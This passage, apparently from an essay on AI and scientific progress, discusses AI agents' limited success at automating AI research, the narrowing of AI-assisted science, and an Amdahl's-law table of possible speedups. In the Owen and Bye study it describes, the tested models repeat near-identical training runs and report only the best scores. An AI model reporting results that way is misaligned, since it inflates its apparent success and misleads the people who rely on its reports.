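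Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, warns in a passage quoted by Willison (2026) that people are using up good open problems faster than new ones appear. Researchers may also stop sharing promising ideas, because even a rumour that someone is working on a problem can lead others to attack it with AI. Both concerns fit Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that solving problems is partly a means to understanding. Nobody has yet measured either effect.

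### Research that is harder to check

AI has done much worse at inventing new methods for its own field. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to devise a new way of improving a language model after its initial training. Each had 3,000 hours on graphics processors and no internet access. Owen and Bye compared the results with a method people had recently published, which neither model had seen.

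GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain, after an adjustment for slower training, and Claude Fable 5 made no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs and reported the best scores. If chance typically moves a score by one point, the best of ten runs of a useless method will look about 1.5 points better than it is. Newer models that had probably seen the human method in training did better but still could not match it, so coming up with the idea was not the only obstacle.

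This was a single task, but other tests gave similar results. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, along with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The agents did all the engineering without help but made little progress on the questions. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the best models averaged 65 percent on a wider range of tasks from Epoch AI's own work.

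A computer can reject a false proof at the first bad step, but a training method may need many expensive runs to tell a small gain from luck, and someone must also judge whether the idea is new and worth having. These results may soon be out of date. Owen and Bye say that recent models do far better than those of a year earlier, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that such abilities are becoming harder to measure.

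### More papers on fewer topics

Scientists who use AI publish more papers, receive more citations and win promotion sooner, according to research by James Evans and his co-authors. The same research finds that AI-assisted work is concentrated on a smaller set of popular questions, as Programmable Mutter's *AI is great for scientists. Perhaps it's not so great for science* explains. These are associations, and more productive scientists may be taking up AI first, as they did with computers in the 1950s.

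Boudou and McKeon found that researchers who got more supercomputer time moved toward less crowded topics, in contrast to the narrowing seen with AI. This may be because AI works best where data are already plentiful, which is usually where many people have already worked.

*Scientific Discovery in the Age of AI and Supercomputing* (Bianchini, Geuna and Shermatov, 2025) reports more encouraging results. It estimates, from over five million papers, how likely a paper was to introduce a term that later papers reused. The chance was about 5 percent for papers that used neither AI nor a supercomputer, 7 to 8 percent for those that used one, and 16 percent for those that used both. Part of this gap may arise because stronger research groups are more likely to have both, or because some of the new terms are names for new computing techniques.

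Peer review is already under strain. Blekhman writes that finding scientists willing to review a paper now takes months. In AI research itself, some people can put their names to close to 100 papers a year, according to Narayanan and Kapoor. They see one possible benefit in papers becoming so easy to write, since universities may then have to stop judging researchers by how much they publish.

### A rough estimate for three kinds of field

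Amdahl's law can turn the delays in the computing cases into a rough estimate for AI. Each calculation starts with a past delay and divides it into work that AI could speed up and everything else:

*new delay = past delay × (AI's share ÷ AI's speedup + remaining share ÷ speedup of the rest)*

The closest precedent for a field limited by reasoning, where results are easy to check, is weather forecasting, which took eight years to become useful and where forecasters could check their results every day. The estimate for a field limited by data uses the 33 years from the first protein simulation in 1977 to the accurate folding runs of 2010, which depended on force fields fitted partly to measurements. The estimate for a field limited by experiments uses the roughly 25 years in which Boeing cut its wing tests from 77 to 11.

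The shares of work that AI could speed up (90, 50 and 20 percent) are guesses. In the basic estimate, AI makes that work ten times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged. Each of the other columns changes one assumption. All figures are in years.

| Limited by | Past delay | Basic estimate | AI's part 100 times as fast | Rest twice as fast | AI's share 20 points lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 8 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 3.0 |
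| Data | 33 | 18.2 | 16.7 | 9.9 | 24.1 |
| Experiments | 25 | 20.5 | 20.1 | 10.5 | 25.0 |

The differences between computers and AI affect different parts of the estimate. Easier programming is part of AI's speedup. AI's share is lower when people have to find its plausible errors by hand, which is why easy checking matters so much in mathematics. Access does not change these figures because they describe leading groups, not the universities that got computers last.

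Learning from data can shorten the timetable or lengthen it. If a field already has the data, AI's share might be 90 percent instead of 50, which would cut the estimate from 18 years to about six. Learned weather models, which had decades of records to train on, took about three years.

For fields limited by data or experiments, the speed of the remaining work matters far more than the speed of AI. Making AI's part 100 times as fast instead of 10 times saves less than two years, while doubling the speed of the remaining work saves eight to ten years. For fields limited by reasoning, the choice of precedent matters most. Starting from the 37 years the Metropolis algorithm took to reach ordinary statistics would raise the estimate from 1.5 years to seven.

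In mathematics, the wait has so far been close to the lower figure. In July 2025, AI reached a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students, and OpenAI released its 372 results 15 months later. But the wait was 30 years if it is counted from 1996, when a program proved the Robbins conjecture.

Amodei's forecast for biology requires much more than fast reasoning. If biology resembles the experiment-limited field in the table, a tenfold acceleration would cut 25 years to two and a half. Even if AI did its share of the work instantly, the rest would have to go eight times as fast. Amodei expects many experiments to run in parallel and AI to invent better laboratory methods. Blekhman expects grants, approvals and work with animals to take as long as they do now until institutions change. Biologists could begin to settle this by recording how many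 experiments and how many months of waiting each successful project needs with and without AI.
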